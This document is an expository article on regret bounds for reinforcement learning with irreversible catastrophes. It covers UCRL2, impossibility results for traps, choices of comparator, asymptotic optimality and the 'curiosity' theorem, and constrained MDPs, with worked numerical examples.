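# Regret guarantees in reinforcement learning when catastrophic actions must be avoided

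## Regret and irreversible mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the learner finds out how to act by trial and error. It repeatedly takes an action, receives a numerical reward and observes what has changed, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. The learner does not know beforehand which actions are good, so some of those it tries turn out badly. A regret guarantee is a theorem that limits the total reward lost through those bad choices. Most known guarantees assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. That assumption fails when a car crashes or a patient dies in surgery, so such cases need different guarantees.

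### States, rewards and regret

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states, A actions, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state and action, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the action to take in each state. The horizon T is the number of steps in a single run.

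Suppose a machine is either working or broken. The learner earns 1 on each step that begins with the machine working and 0 on each step that begins with it broken. While the machine works, the learner can take action a, which keeps it working, or action b, which breaks it. Once it is broken, a repair succeeds with probability p on each step, whatever the learner does. The best policy always takes a and earns T over T steps. A learner that does not know what the two actions do may try b, which leaves the machine broken for 1/p steps on average. If p is 0.1, trying b once loses the learner about 10 units of reward.

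Regret is the expected total reward of a comparator minus the expected total reward of the learner. The comparator is the best policy for the MDP, followed from the first step by an agent that already knows the transition probabilities. A learner that tries b once and never again has a regret of about 10, however long the run. One that tries b every hundredth step forever loses about a tenth of all the reward available, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A learner that tries b only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 10 trials in the first thousand steps and 20 in the first million. Its regret is at most about 100 after a thousand steps and 200 after a million, so its average regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.0002.

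Regret is sublinear if its average over T steps goes to 0 as T grows. The learner's reward per step then approaches the comparator's, which would be hard without learning what matters about the environment. For this reason, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses sublinear regret to formalize the idea that an agent learns its environment, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee for it. The criterion limits only total regret, so the learner can keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough, and there is no separate limit on how bad any one mistake can be.

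Some authors discount future rewards instead of fixing the horizon T. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. These weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) treats a discounted problem as similar to one with a horizon of about that length. A discount factor of 0.999 corresponds to roughly 1,000 steps, and letting γ approach 1 is analogous to letting T grow.

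### A guarantee for environments without traps

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives the standard result for long runs without resets. Its bound depends on the diameter D of the MDP, which is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. The machine takes one step to go from working to broken and an average of 1/p steps to go back, so its diameter is 1/p. An MDP with finite diameter is called communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Writers on safe exploration often call this property "ergodic", but Jaksch and colleagues reserve that term for the stronger condition that every policy eventually reaches every state.

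Their algorithm, UCRL2, applies the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. At the start of each phase, it uses all the data so far to estimate the average reward and transition probabilities for each state-action pair, with a margin of error around each estimate. After N visits to a pair, the margin is proportional to 1/√N, apart from a logarithmic factor. Every MDP that fits within the margins counts as plausible. UCRL2 then searches for the plausible MDP that allows the highest long-run average reward, and for a policy that (nearly) achieves it there. It follows this policy until the number of visits to some pair has doubled, then starts a new phase.

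An optimistic learner either earns nearly the best possible reward or collects the information it lacked. As long as the true MDP is among the plausible ones, which holds with high probability, the optimistic average reward is at least as high as the true optimum, up to a small numerical tolerance. The regret in a phase is therefore no more than the gap between the reward in the optimistic model and the reward the learner actually gets. A large gap means that the model was wrong about state-action pairs the learner has just been visiting, and the data from those visits shrink the margins.

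With probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T > 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Apart from the logarithm, this bound grows like √T, so it is sublinear. The factor D comes from errors about transitions. Such an error matters only to the extent that the possible next states differ in value. In a communicating MDP, their values differ by at most D, because the learner could travel from the worse state to the better one in at most D steps on average and would miss at most D units of reward on the way. Each error about a transition probability therefore adds at most its own size times a multiple of D to the regret.

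Jaksch and colleagues define regret as T times the optimal average reward, minus the learner's total reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed T, and their bound is informative only if it is below T. This requires T to exceed 1,156 · D² · S² · A · log(T/δ). For the machine, with two states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the bound becomes informative after about 18 million steps if p is 0.1 and after about 2.3 billion if p is 0.01. If p is 0, it never becomes informative.

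The constant 34 is larger than necessary, and a sharper analysis would shorten these times, but the dependence on the diameter is harder to remove. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any large enough D and any T ≥ DSA, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D on which expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). When D = T/(SA), this bound equals 0.015 · T. No algorithm therefore has sublinear regret in the worst case once the time needed to recover is a fixed fraction of the run.

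Later work has replaced the diameter with a smaller quantity, the span, which is the largest difference in total reward, under an optimal policy, between starting in one state and starting in another. For the machine, the span is 1/p, exactly the reward lost in one breakdown. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) reports that the best possible rate is √(span · SAT), up to logarithmic factors, and that the first practical algorithm to reach it did so only for T above span^10 · S^40 · A^20. The paper's algorithm needs only about span · S³ · A steps if it knows the span in advance. The paper also proves that, without that knowledge, no algorithm can avoid an additional term of order span² · SA. These are large improvements for environments in which a mistake loses a lot of reward, but they don't help when a mistake loses all future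 reward.

An infinite diameter can also arise without any danger, when the description of the environment includes states that no policy can reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of an arrangement of bricks in the video game Breakout that cannot occur from the opening position. Optimistic algorithms assign high rewards to such states and keep trying to reach them, which gives linear regret. The paper's algorithm, TUCRL, avoids this by ruling out a transition to an unseen state once the learner has tried the relevant action about √(t/(SA)) times by step t without observing that transition. But the guarantee still requires that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, so it does not cover environments where the learner can enter a state it cannot leave.

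### The impossibility result

Now let p be 0, so that a broken machine stays broken. The broken state is then a trap, a state from which the learner can never recover the lost long-run reward. The learner starts with a working machine in one of two environments, but does not know which. In the first, action a keeps the machine working and action b breaks it forever. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

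Before its first action, the learner has seen only the starting state, which is the same in both environments. Any algorithm therefore chooses a first with the same probability x in both. In the first environment, the comparator earns T. The learner chooses b first with probability 1 − x, in which case it earns 1 on the first step and 0 on the remaining T − 1, so its expected regret is at least (1 − x)(T − 1). In the second environment, a is the fatal first action, so expected regret is at least x(T − 1). The two lower bounds add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more, which is 499.5 for a run of 1,000 steps.

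No algorithm can improve on this bound, because the proof puts no limit on memory or computation. The bound holds even if the learner knows T, the rewards, and that one of these two environments is the real one. It is tight, because a learner that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action and then repeats that action has a regret of exactly (T − 1)/2 in both environments. A learner that always takes action a first has no regret in the first environment and T − 1 in the second. The result is essentially the same with discounting. A wrong first action loses γ/(1 − γ) in discounted reward, which is 999 for γ = 0.999, and half of that is again 499.5.

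Kosoy's example with the exchanged actions has older variants. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), credits Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence with a version in which one action leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever. Osband and Van Roy call that version "Heaven and hell" and note that if each action is equally likely to be the good one, expected regret is at least T/2, even for an agent that knows everything else about the problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

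### Why ordinary exploration enters the traps

The proof shows that every learner fails in some environment. Learners designed for environments without traps also tend to enter a trap even after they have found a good way to avoid it. Suppose that the safe action a earns 0.9 per step instead of 1. As UCRL2 repeats a, its confidence interval around 0.9 shrinks until it excludes 1. UCRL2 has no data on b, so its set of plausible MDPs still includes one in which b leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. The optimistic policy therefore takes b and enters the trap. (If a earned 1, the highest possible reward, the policy would have no reason to prefer b.) Other algorithms enter traps because they give a bonus for novelty. R-MAX, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe it in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, adds the largest possible reward to every transition that the learner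 does not yet know well. Such a bonus does little harm in a trap-free environment because, in their words, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Their counterexample is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

Random exploration makes a learner try b even when it has no reason to. If the learner picks one of the two actions at random on 1% of its steps, it takes b with probability at least 0.5% on each step. Where b breaks the machine, the chance that the machine still works after 1,000 steps is below 1%. Lowering the exploration rate over time helps only if the exploration probabilities have a finite sum. If the sum is infinite, as with a rate of 1/t, independent random choices eventually take b with probability 1. If the sum is finite, the learner may never try b, which is a failure in every environment where b is the better action.

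Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general result of this kind. They consider agents that are guaranteed to eventually act almost optimally, given the situation they are in by then, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret, because an agent stuck in a trap still meets it. Yet if the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, where "incapacitated" means that it no longer gets recognizable opportunities to destroy itself.

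The central step in the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose the agent, in some recurring situation, tries a course of action only finitely many times. Some computable environment looks exactly like the real one up to that point, but gives maximal reward forever after one more attempt. The agent has no evidence against this environment, and the guarantee covers it, so the agent has to make another attempt, and for the same reason the one after it. If each attempt has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to 0.

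How much this result matters for a real system depends on which environments the guarantee must cover. The argument requires an environment in which the dangerous action yields a high reward on the next attempt, so it fails if the designer can rule out such environments in advance. A learner that maximizes expected reward under its prior beliefs may also stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth taking, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. The impossibility result still applies to this learner, and with equal prior odds on the two machines, its expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2.

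### Ways out

A positive result must exclude one of the two environments, count the loss differently, or give the learner a way to tell the environments apart before it acts. Plaut and colleagues sort the existing work along these lines. Most papers assume that the learner can recover from any error or that something resets it. Others change the comparator, for instance to one that starts from whatever state the learner has reached. A smaller group gives the learner prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe, usually in constrained MDPs, which have costs as well as rewards. The remaining approach lets the learner ask a mentor for an action during the run.

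Leike and colleagues extend the assumption of recovery to environments without a finite set of states. They call an environment recoverable if the loss from following the worst possible policy for the first t − 1 steps, instead of the optimal one, goes to 0 as t grows. The loss is the difference in expected value from step t onward, with the optimal policy acting from then on in both cases. They prove that in a recoverable environment, any learner whose expected value converges to the optimal value has sublinear regret. The proof requires that the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and that the effective horizon, the stretch of future that carries nearly all the weight, grows more slowly than t. The theorem does not give a specific rate for the growth of regret.

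Under ordinary discounting, the condition can fail even when mistakes are repairable. In the repairable machine example with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the worst policy breaks the machine just before the switch. However late the switch comes, the value of a broken machine is then about 47% of the value of a working one, so the machine is not recoverable in this sense, although a repair takes only 10 steps on average. If the effective horizon grows without limit, those 10 steps matter less and less and the condition holds. With p = 0, the condition fails under any discounting.

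Resets are a simpler way to limit the damage. The run is divided into K episodes of H steps, with T = KH, and every episode starts with a working machine. In the two-environment problem, the learner can then try b in the first episode, lose at most H − 1, and act correctly from the second episode on. For 100 episodes of 10 steps, its total regret is at most 9, compared with 499.5 without resets. But someone has to supply a new machine after the first episode. Osband and Van Roy suggest that an artificial episode length can be natural even where nothing resets, such as one day for a power plant. That may be a sensible way to plan production, but a plant that breaks one day is still broken the next. Kosoy objects that episodic guarantees allow many fatal mistakes during training, which is unacceptable for a spacecraft or for surgery unless a simulation captures everything that can go wrong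 in the physical world.

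## Choosing the policy the learner is measured against

The impossibility result applies when the comparator is the best policy for the true MDP, followed from the first step. One response is to choose a less demanding comparator, such as the best policy that obeys a safety rule, the policy of a human expert, or the best policy from whatever state the learner has reached. Each choice changes what "regret" means. Under some of these definitions, a learner can lose all chance of future reward on the first step and still have sublinear regret.

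### An example with three actions

Suppose a learner has T = 100 steps and starts in a state with three actions. Working pays 0.6 and leaves the learner where it is. Gambling pays 0 and leads with probability 0.9 to a good state, which pays 1 on every later step, and with probability 0.1 to ruin, a state that pays 0 forever. Leaping pays 0 and always leads to ruin. In the good state and in ruin, all actions have the same effect.

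A learner that works on every step earns 60, one that gambles on the first step expects to earn 0.9 × 99 = 89.1, and one that leaps earns nothing. Gambling at once is optimal because each step of work before the gamble earns 0.6 but gives up an expected 0.9. Working is better only when fewer than three steps remain. The learner in this example already knows the rewards and probabilities, so any difference in regret comes from the choice of comparator.

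Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over the T steps from the starting state, and let J(L) be the learner's expected total reward.

### The best policy overall

The standard comparator is the unrestricted optimum, the policy with the highest J(π) of all. Regret is then

max over all π of J(π) − J(L).

Leike and colleagues use this definition for environments of any kind and count undiscounted rewards even when the learner plans with discounting. Regret in this sense is never negative. In the example, it is 29.1 for the learner that works, 0 for the one that gambles and 89.1 for the one that leaps.

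Over T steps, the learner that works has a regret of 0.3T − 0.9, which is linear. To achieve sublinear regret, a learner must therefore gamble with a probability that approaches 1 as T grows, so its probability of ruin approaches 0.1. Knowing all the numbers would not lower this risk, because the learner would then gamble on the first step. A 0.1 probability of ruin may be acceptable if ruin means that a trial project runs out of money, but if it means that a patient dies, the designer needs a comparator that does not gamble.

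### The best safe policy

The designer can restrict the comparator to a set of policies, Π_safe, which gives the regret

max over π in Π_safe of J(π) − J(L).

If Π_safe contains the policies that never risk ruin, the best of them works on every step and earns 60. Measured against that policy, the learner that works has no regret, the learner that leaps has a regret of 60, and the learner that gambles has a regret of 60 − 89.1 = −29.1. The gambling learner therefore satisfies any regret bound that the safe policy satisfies, and it would still do so if the gamble ended in ruin 39% of the time.

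This happens with any fixed comparator. Regret is then a constant minus the learner's expected reward, and a different comparator changes only the constant. In the example, the restriction lowers every learner's regret by 29.1, so the learner that gambles still has 29.1 less regret than the learner that works. The restriction is still useful because it lets a learner that stays safe attain sublinear regret, but it does not forbid any behaviour. To rule out the gamble, a guarantee needs a separate condition on the learner's behaviour, such as a limit on its probability of ruin. These conditions vary greatly in strictness, as the next section explains.

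*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) compares the learner in each episode with the optimal policy of a constrained problem. For safety, it relies on a separate prior policy, already known to be safe, which takes over when the learner's model of the dynamics is too uncertain. Part of the regret is the reward that the optimal constrained policy would lose if the same takeover rule interrupted it, and the rest comes from planning with an inaccurate model.

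### Two definitions of catastrophe

The safe set in the example depends on the designer's decision that ruin must not happen. Kosoy instead derives safety from the rewards. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the highest expected discounted reward from state s when the first action is a, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, Q(s, a, γ) approaches a limit Q⁰(s, a), the best long-run reward per step that the learner can still expect after taking a in s. An action is safe in s if no other action has a higher Q⁰. A catastrophe is therefore an action that lowers the best long-run reward the learner can expect.

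In the starting state of the example, gambling has a Q⁰ of 0.9, and so does working, because a learner that works once can still gamble on the next step. Leaping has a Q⁰ of 0, so it is the only unsafe action. The gamble's 10% chance of ruin does not make it a catastrophe, because the expected value of 0.9 already includes that chance. If the designer has instead forbidden ruin, the gamble carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Whether a learner that "avoids catastrophe" may gamble therefore depends on how catastrophe is defined.

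Safety in Kosoy's sense does not guarantee a high reward either. A learner that works forever takes a safe action on every step, yet its regret against the best policy is linear because it never gambles. Kosoy gives a more extreme case, in which actions have no lasting effects. Every action is then safe, so a policy that picks actions at random is safe too, but its regret is linear unless all actions give the same reward. For this reason Kosoy separately defines the actions that are optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. In the gambling example, gambling is the only such action, and it is optimal for every γ above 2/3.

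Kosoy's definition doesn't require anyone to list the forbidden outcomes, but it depends on the rewards being right. If the gamble succeeded only half the time, its Q⁰ would be 0.5, and it would count as unsafe because working forever earns 0.6 per step. The threshold is a success probability of 0.6, which depends on the reward for working and not on how bad ruin is. The definition also misses harms that the reward function does not record. If ruin stood for an unrecorded injury to a bystander, and the learner went on earning 1 per step afterwards, leaping would count as both safe and optimal.

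A designer who forbids an outcome outright avoids this dependence on the rewards, but has to specify the outcome or find someone who can recognize it. In one of their models, Plaut and colleagues treat catastrophe as an event with its own probability. The action at step t avoids catastrophe with probability μ_t, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is the product of these probabilities over all T steps. It is 1 for the learner that works, 0.9 for the learner that gambles and 0 for the learner that leaps, whatever the rewards are.

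### A mentor's policy

If nobody can write down the safe set, the comparator can be the policy of a mentor, a person or program that the learner can ask for an action. With π^m for the mentor's policy, the regret is

J(π^m) − J(L).

Plaut and colleagues use this definition and do not assume that the mentor is optimal. If the mentor works, the regrets are the same as when learners are measured against the best safe policy, and if the mentor gambles, they are the same as against the best policy overall. Against a mentor who leaps, the learner that leaps has no regret and the learner that works has a regret of −60. A bound on this kind of regret is therefore only as reassuring as the mentor's behavior. Even with a careful mentor, the bound does not by itself rule out a profitable gamble.

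The definition compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the learner. Suppose the mentor works and the learner leaps on the first step. The mentor keeps earning 0.6 per step while the learner earns nothing, so the regret is 60. If the definition instead counted the mentor's actions only in the states the learner visits, the regret would be just 0.6, because after the first step the mentor would also be in ruin and earn 0.

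A mentor can also show the learner what is safe without being the comparator. Kosoy's learner consults a mentor, but its regret is still measured against the best policy overall.

### The best policy from the learner's current state

Other definitions compare the learner, on each step, with the best policy from the state it has reached. Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, define the regret of a single run without resets as

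the sum, for t from 1 to T, of V*(s_t) − V^{π_t}(s_t).

Here s_t is the learner's state at step t, and V*(s_t) is the highest expected discounted reward from that state. V^{π_t}(s_t) is the expected discounted reward from s_t if the learner kept to its current policy π_t forever. (These values are not multiplied by 1 − γ.)

With γ = 0.99, the value of the starting state is 60 for working, 89.1 for gambling and 0 for leaping, the same as the totals over 100 steps. The learner that works falls short of the optimal value by 29.1 on every step, so its regret keeps growing and reaches 2,910 after 100 steps. The learner that leaps falls short by 89.1 on the first step. After that it is in ruin, where every policy is worth 0, so its regret stays at 89.1 however long the run.

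| Comparator | Regret of working | Regret of gambling | Regret of leaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy overall | 29.1 | 0 | 89.1 |
| Best safe policy, or a mentor who works | 0 | −29.1 | 60 |
| A mentor who leaps | −60 | −89.1 | 0 |
| Best policy from the current state, γ = 0.99 | 2,910 | 0 | 89.1 |

Regret of this kind can be sublinear even where there are traps. Ji and Li's algorithm has regret of order √(SAT/(1−γ)³), up to logarithmic factors, in every finite discounted MDP, with no condition on the diameter. This rate applies once T exceeds about SA/(1−γ)^13, which for γ = 0.99 is 10^26 steps per state-action pair. The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result because, in the problem of the two machines, a wrong first action adds less than 1/(1−γ) to the sum, however long the machine then stays broken.

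A more lenient version compares V*(s_t) with the reward that the learner goes on to earn as its policy changes. If a learner works for 10 steps and then gambles, each of those 10 steps adds 29.1 under Ji and Li's definition, for a total of 291. The total is only about 15.5 in the lenient version, because the reward counted at each step includes what the learner earns from the later gamble.

Some episodic guarantees work similarly. Kosoy points out that authors who don't assume resets sometimes take the learner's behaviour in earlier episodes as given and measure only how much better it could have done in the current one. If the 100 steps form 10 episodes of 10 steps each, the best policy for a single episode gambles, with an expected reward of 8.1. The learner that leaps has a regret of 8.1 in the first episode and 0 in all the others. The learner that works has a regret of 2.1 per episode,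 or 21 in total, which is more than twice as high.

Plaut and colleagues describe comparisons that start from the learner's current state as a less obvious form of the assumption that all errors are recoverable. These comparisons are a reasonable way to judge whether a learner acts well in that state if the assumption holds. Otherwise, low regret may mean either that the learner acts well or that it has already made an error so damaging that no policy could do much better from there.

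A related criterion, known as PAC-MDP, limits the number of mistakes instead of their sum. On all but a limited number of steps, the value of the learner's policy must be within ε of V*(s_t), where the limit is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and the effective horizon. The learner that leaps makes one such mistake, and the learner that works makes one on every step. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, objects to this criterion for a different reason: algorithms that satisfy it explore for so long that they earn little for most of their useful life. Kawaguchi therefore replaces V* with a lower standard, the h-reachable optimal value:

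V*_h(s) = max over a of the sum over s′ of P_h(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V*_h(s′)].

V*_h differs from V* in its transition model, P_h. For each state-action pair, P_h is the estimate closest to the true transition probabilities that the learner could reach with h more samples of that pair. Here h is a number of samples, not steps, and the learner does not have to collect them. Suppose that an action succeeds with probability 0.9 and that the learner has tried it once and failed, so its estimate is 0. If they all succeed, one more sample would raise the estimate to 1/2, four more to 4/5, and nine more to exactly 9/10. With h = 0, the comparator is the best policy under the learner's current estimates. As h grows, V*_h approaches V*.

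Kawaguchi's algorithm is optimistic within these limits. For each pair it assumes the most favourable model that h more samples could produce, and the time it spends on deliberate exploration has a bound proportional to h. In a five-state test problem it received more reward per step than four earlier algorithms. A smaller h reduces the number of repeated trials, but it does not protect the learner from traps, because one trial is enough to enter a trap. If the learner has never tried an action, all h hypothetical samples can lead to the best state, so the action looks as good as possible for any h of at least 1.

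### Asymptotic optimality

The comparison from the current state also underlies a criterion for environments that are not MDPs, where the next observation can depend on the entire history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t grows.

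Here h_t is the history before step t, and both values are expected discounted rewards from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first n steps goes to 0 as n grows. Such a policy can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they take up goes to 0.

In the three-action environment with γ = 0.99, an agent that leaps has a difference of 0.891 on the first step and 0 from then on. An agent that works has a difference of 0.291 at every step, so it fails both versions. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that, by their definitions, an agent that deliberately entered an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal, and they think this is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

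Strong asymptotic optimality is lenient about traps, but it is stricter than sublinear regret in one respect. An agent that takes a bad action only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can have sublinear regret. But if its two actions give rewards of 0 and 1, as in an example by Leike and colleagues, its value on each of those steps is at least 1 − γ below the optimum, so the difference does not converge to 0 and the agent is only weakly asymptotically optimal.

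Lattimore and Hutter proved that strong asymptotic optimality is too strict for any deterministic policy to satisfy in all deterministic computable environments, whichever computable discount function is used. In their proof, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop taking the zero-reward action many times in a row. But there is another environment where the policy would receive the same observations and rewards, and where taking that action enough times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never does so, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

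This argument may not apply to a policy that makes random choices, because its probability of exploring can go to 0 while it still explores infinitely often, as with a rate of 1/t. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built such an agent, Inq. It considers experiments of every length and starts or continues each with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain. The total amount to be learned is finite, so the probability of exploring goes to 0. They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, provided that it doesn't plan further and further ahead over time, a condition that ordinary discounting satisfies.

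### Why asymptotically optimal agents try everything

Leike and colleagues observe that an agent like Inq has to explore every trap, because any trap might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues made this observation precise in their 2020 "curiosity" theorem, by which such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem applies to any event (any set of complete histories), including the agent's destruction.

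An event is accessible infinitely often if a program can recognize some type of situation that recurs forever, and following some computable course of action for k steps from such a situation causes the event with probability above some fixed ε. Otherwise, the event "becomes inaccessible". The theorem's condition on rewards, the No Heaven assumption, is that with probability 1, the agent's value in the true environment does not repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 1, the highest possible value. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

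The three-action environment violates the assumption whenever the gamble succeeds, because the good state gives a reward of 1 forever. Suppose instead that the good state gives a reward of 0.95 and that the agent can still leap from it. If the agent reaches this state and never leaps, its history is equally consistent with another environment, in which leaping leads to a reward of 1 forever. Never leaping in that other environment would keep the agent's value 0.05 below the optimum, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually leap there. Until it leaps, it cannot tell the two environments apart, so it also leaps in the real one and ends in ruin.

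This is a simple case of the "Try Everything" lemma, which also covers courses of action that take several steps. Suppose the agent stops taking a single action although it keeps getting the opportunity. In the hypothetical environment, taking the action would have earned the maximum reward each time, while under the No Heaven assumption the agent's own value stays some distance below 1. The agent's value therefore falls short of the optimum again at each missed opportunity, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

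For a course of m steps, the proof is by induction on m. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from the maximum reward, and the same argument applies. The theorem follows because infinitely many completions include infinitely many that do not overlap, and each of these causes the event with probability above ε. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, about situations that make up a lasting fraction of all steps.

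The No Heaven assumption guarantees that the agent always has something to gain in the hypothetical environment. Without it, an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward forever could stop exploring without falling short of the optimum anywhere. The assumption is mild, since few tasks give the maximum reward all the time. The three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal, Inq among them, try everything even without the assumption.

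The theorem does not determine which of the two outcomes occurs, or when. Cohen and colleagues admit that the word "incapacitated" would not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. They think it suits an agent in the physical world, where even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm. If a designer could remove every means of self-destruction and leave the agent able to do its job, the theorem would still hold, but it would not be bad news. The proof applies equally to dangerous, harmless and welcome events.

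The theorem does not apply to agents that maximize expected reward under their prior beliefs, because they can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that step never coming. On the first step, trying the uncertain action is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it on step 100 and receives 0, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent has no reason to explore again, even though the action might start giving rewards on the next step.

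Such an agent is not guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every environment, and the theorem suggests that a designer who worries about destruction should not seek that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose the weaker standard of doing at least as well as a mentor in the long run.

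## Deciding how strictly catastrophe is excluded

Most authors who put a separate condition on the learner's behavior use a constrained MDP (CMDP). There, a catastrophe is an outcome the designer has forbidden, whatever its effect on long-run reward.

### Catastrophe as a cost

The standard reference on CMDPs is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use an episodic version, with K episodes of H steps. Each action a in state s has a mean cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1 as well as a reward. The expected cost of a policy π in one episode is

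C(π) = E[c(s_1, a_1) + … + c(s_H, a_H)].

The designer sets a threshold α, and the comparator is the policy with the highest expected reward among those with C(π) ≤ α. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own threshold.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, show how to express a catastrophe as such a cost. They mark some states as error states, which end the episode, and define a policy's risk as the probability of reaching one. An episode's total cost is 1 if it reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost C(π) equals the policy's risk. For a single action, c(s, a) is the probability that it leads directly to an error state.

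This works only if the learner is penalized once and the penalty is not discounted. If the penalty were 1 for every step spent in a failed state, a crash at step 10 of 100 would add up to 91. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) proves that the chance of visiting any unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits, so a limit on expected visits is still safe, but it can be far stricter than the designer intended. Discounting loosens the limit, because later catastrophes count for less. By a formula in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), a discounted limit meant to keep the risk at 1% over about 100 steps guarantees only about 1.7% when γ is 0.99.

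A simpler idea is to keep a single reward and subtract a large penalty for catastrophe. In a 100-step episode of the gambling example, gambling at once earns 89.1 with a 0.1 chance of ruin, and working earns 60. With a penalty of M for ruin, gambling is worth 89.1 − 0.1M, so the best policy gambles only if M is below 291. In episodes of 200 steps the break-even point is 591, so a penalty of 400 would prevent gambling only in the shorter episodes. Geibel and Wysotzki object that a designer who relies on a penalty does not know how much risk will result. They also think it inappropriate to weigh a chemical plant's yield against an explosion that may kill people.

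With a threshold, the designer chooses the risk directly. If α is 0.05, the best policy in the example tosses a fair coin on the first step, then either gambles at once or works for the whole episode. It earns 74.55 on average, and its chance of ruin is exactly 0.05. The best policy without a coin toss earns only 60, which illustrates Efroni and colleagues' point that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random. The example also shows that the comparator takes all the risk α allows whenever doing so raises its average reward.

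Catastrophic costs are hard to learn from experience. A learner can measure fuel use on every trip, but it observes no cost from fatal crashes until one happens. Even if no crash occurs, the learner needs about 3,000 independent episodes to conclude with 95% confidence that the crash risk per episode is below 0.001.

### Net and positive violation

Let π_k be the learner's policy in episode k. The weakest of the usual conditions is that the net violation,

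the sum, for k from 1 to K, of C(π_k) − α,

is sublinear in K. The average cost per episode then ends up at or below α, apart from an excess that goes to 0. A stricter condition is that the positive violation,

the sum, for k from 1 to K, of max(0, C(π_k) − α),

is sublinear. Positive violation is never smaller than net violation, so a bound on the first is also a bound on the second.

Net violation can be 0 while positive violation grows linearly in the number of episodes, K. If half the episodes have an expected cost of 0 and the other half 2α, the negative and positive terms cancel in the net violation, but the positive violation is αK/2. In the example, this happens when α is 0.05 and the learner gambles in every odd episode and works in every even one. Its reward alternates between 89.1 and 60, an average of 74.55. The best policy within the threshold earns the same average, so the learner's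 regret against it is also 0.

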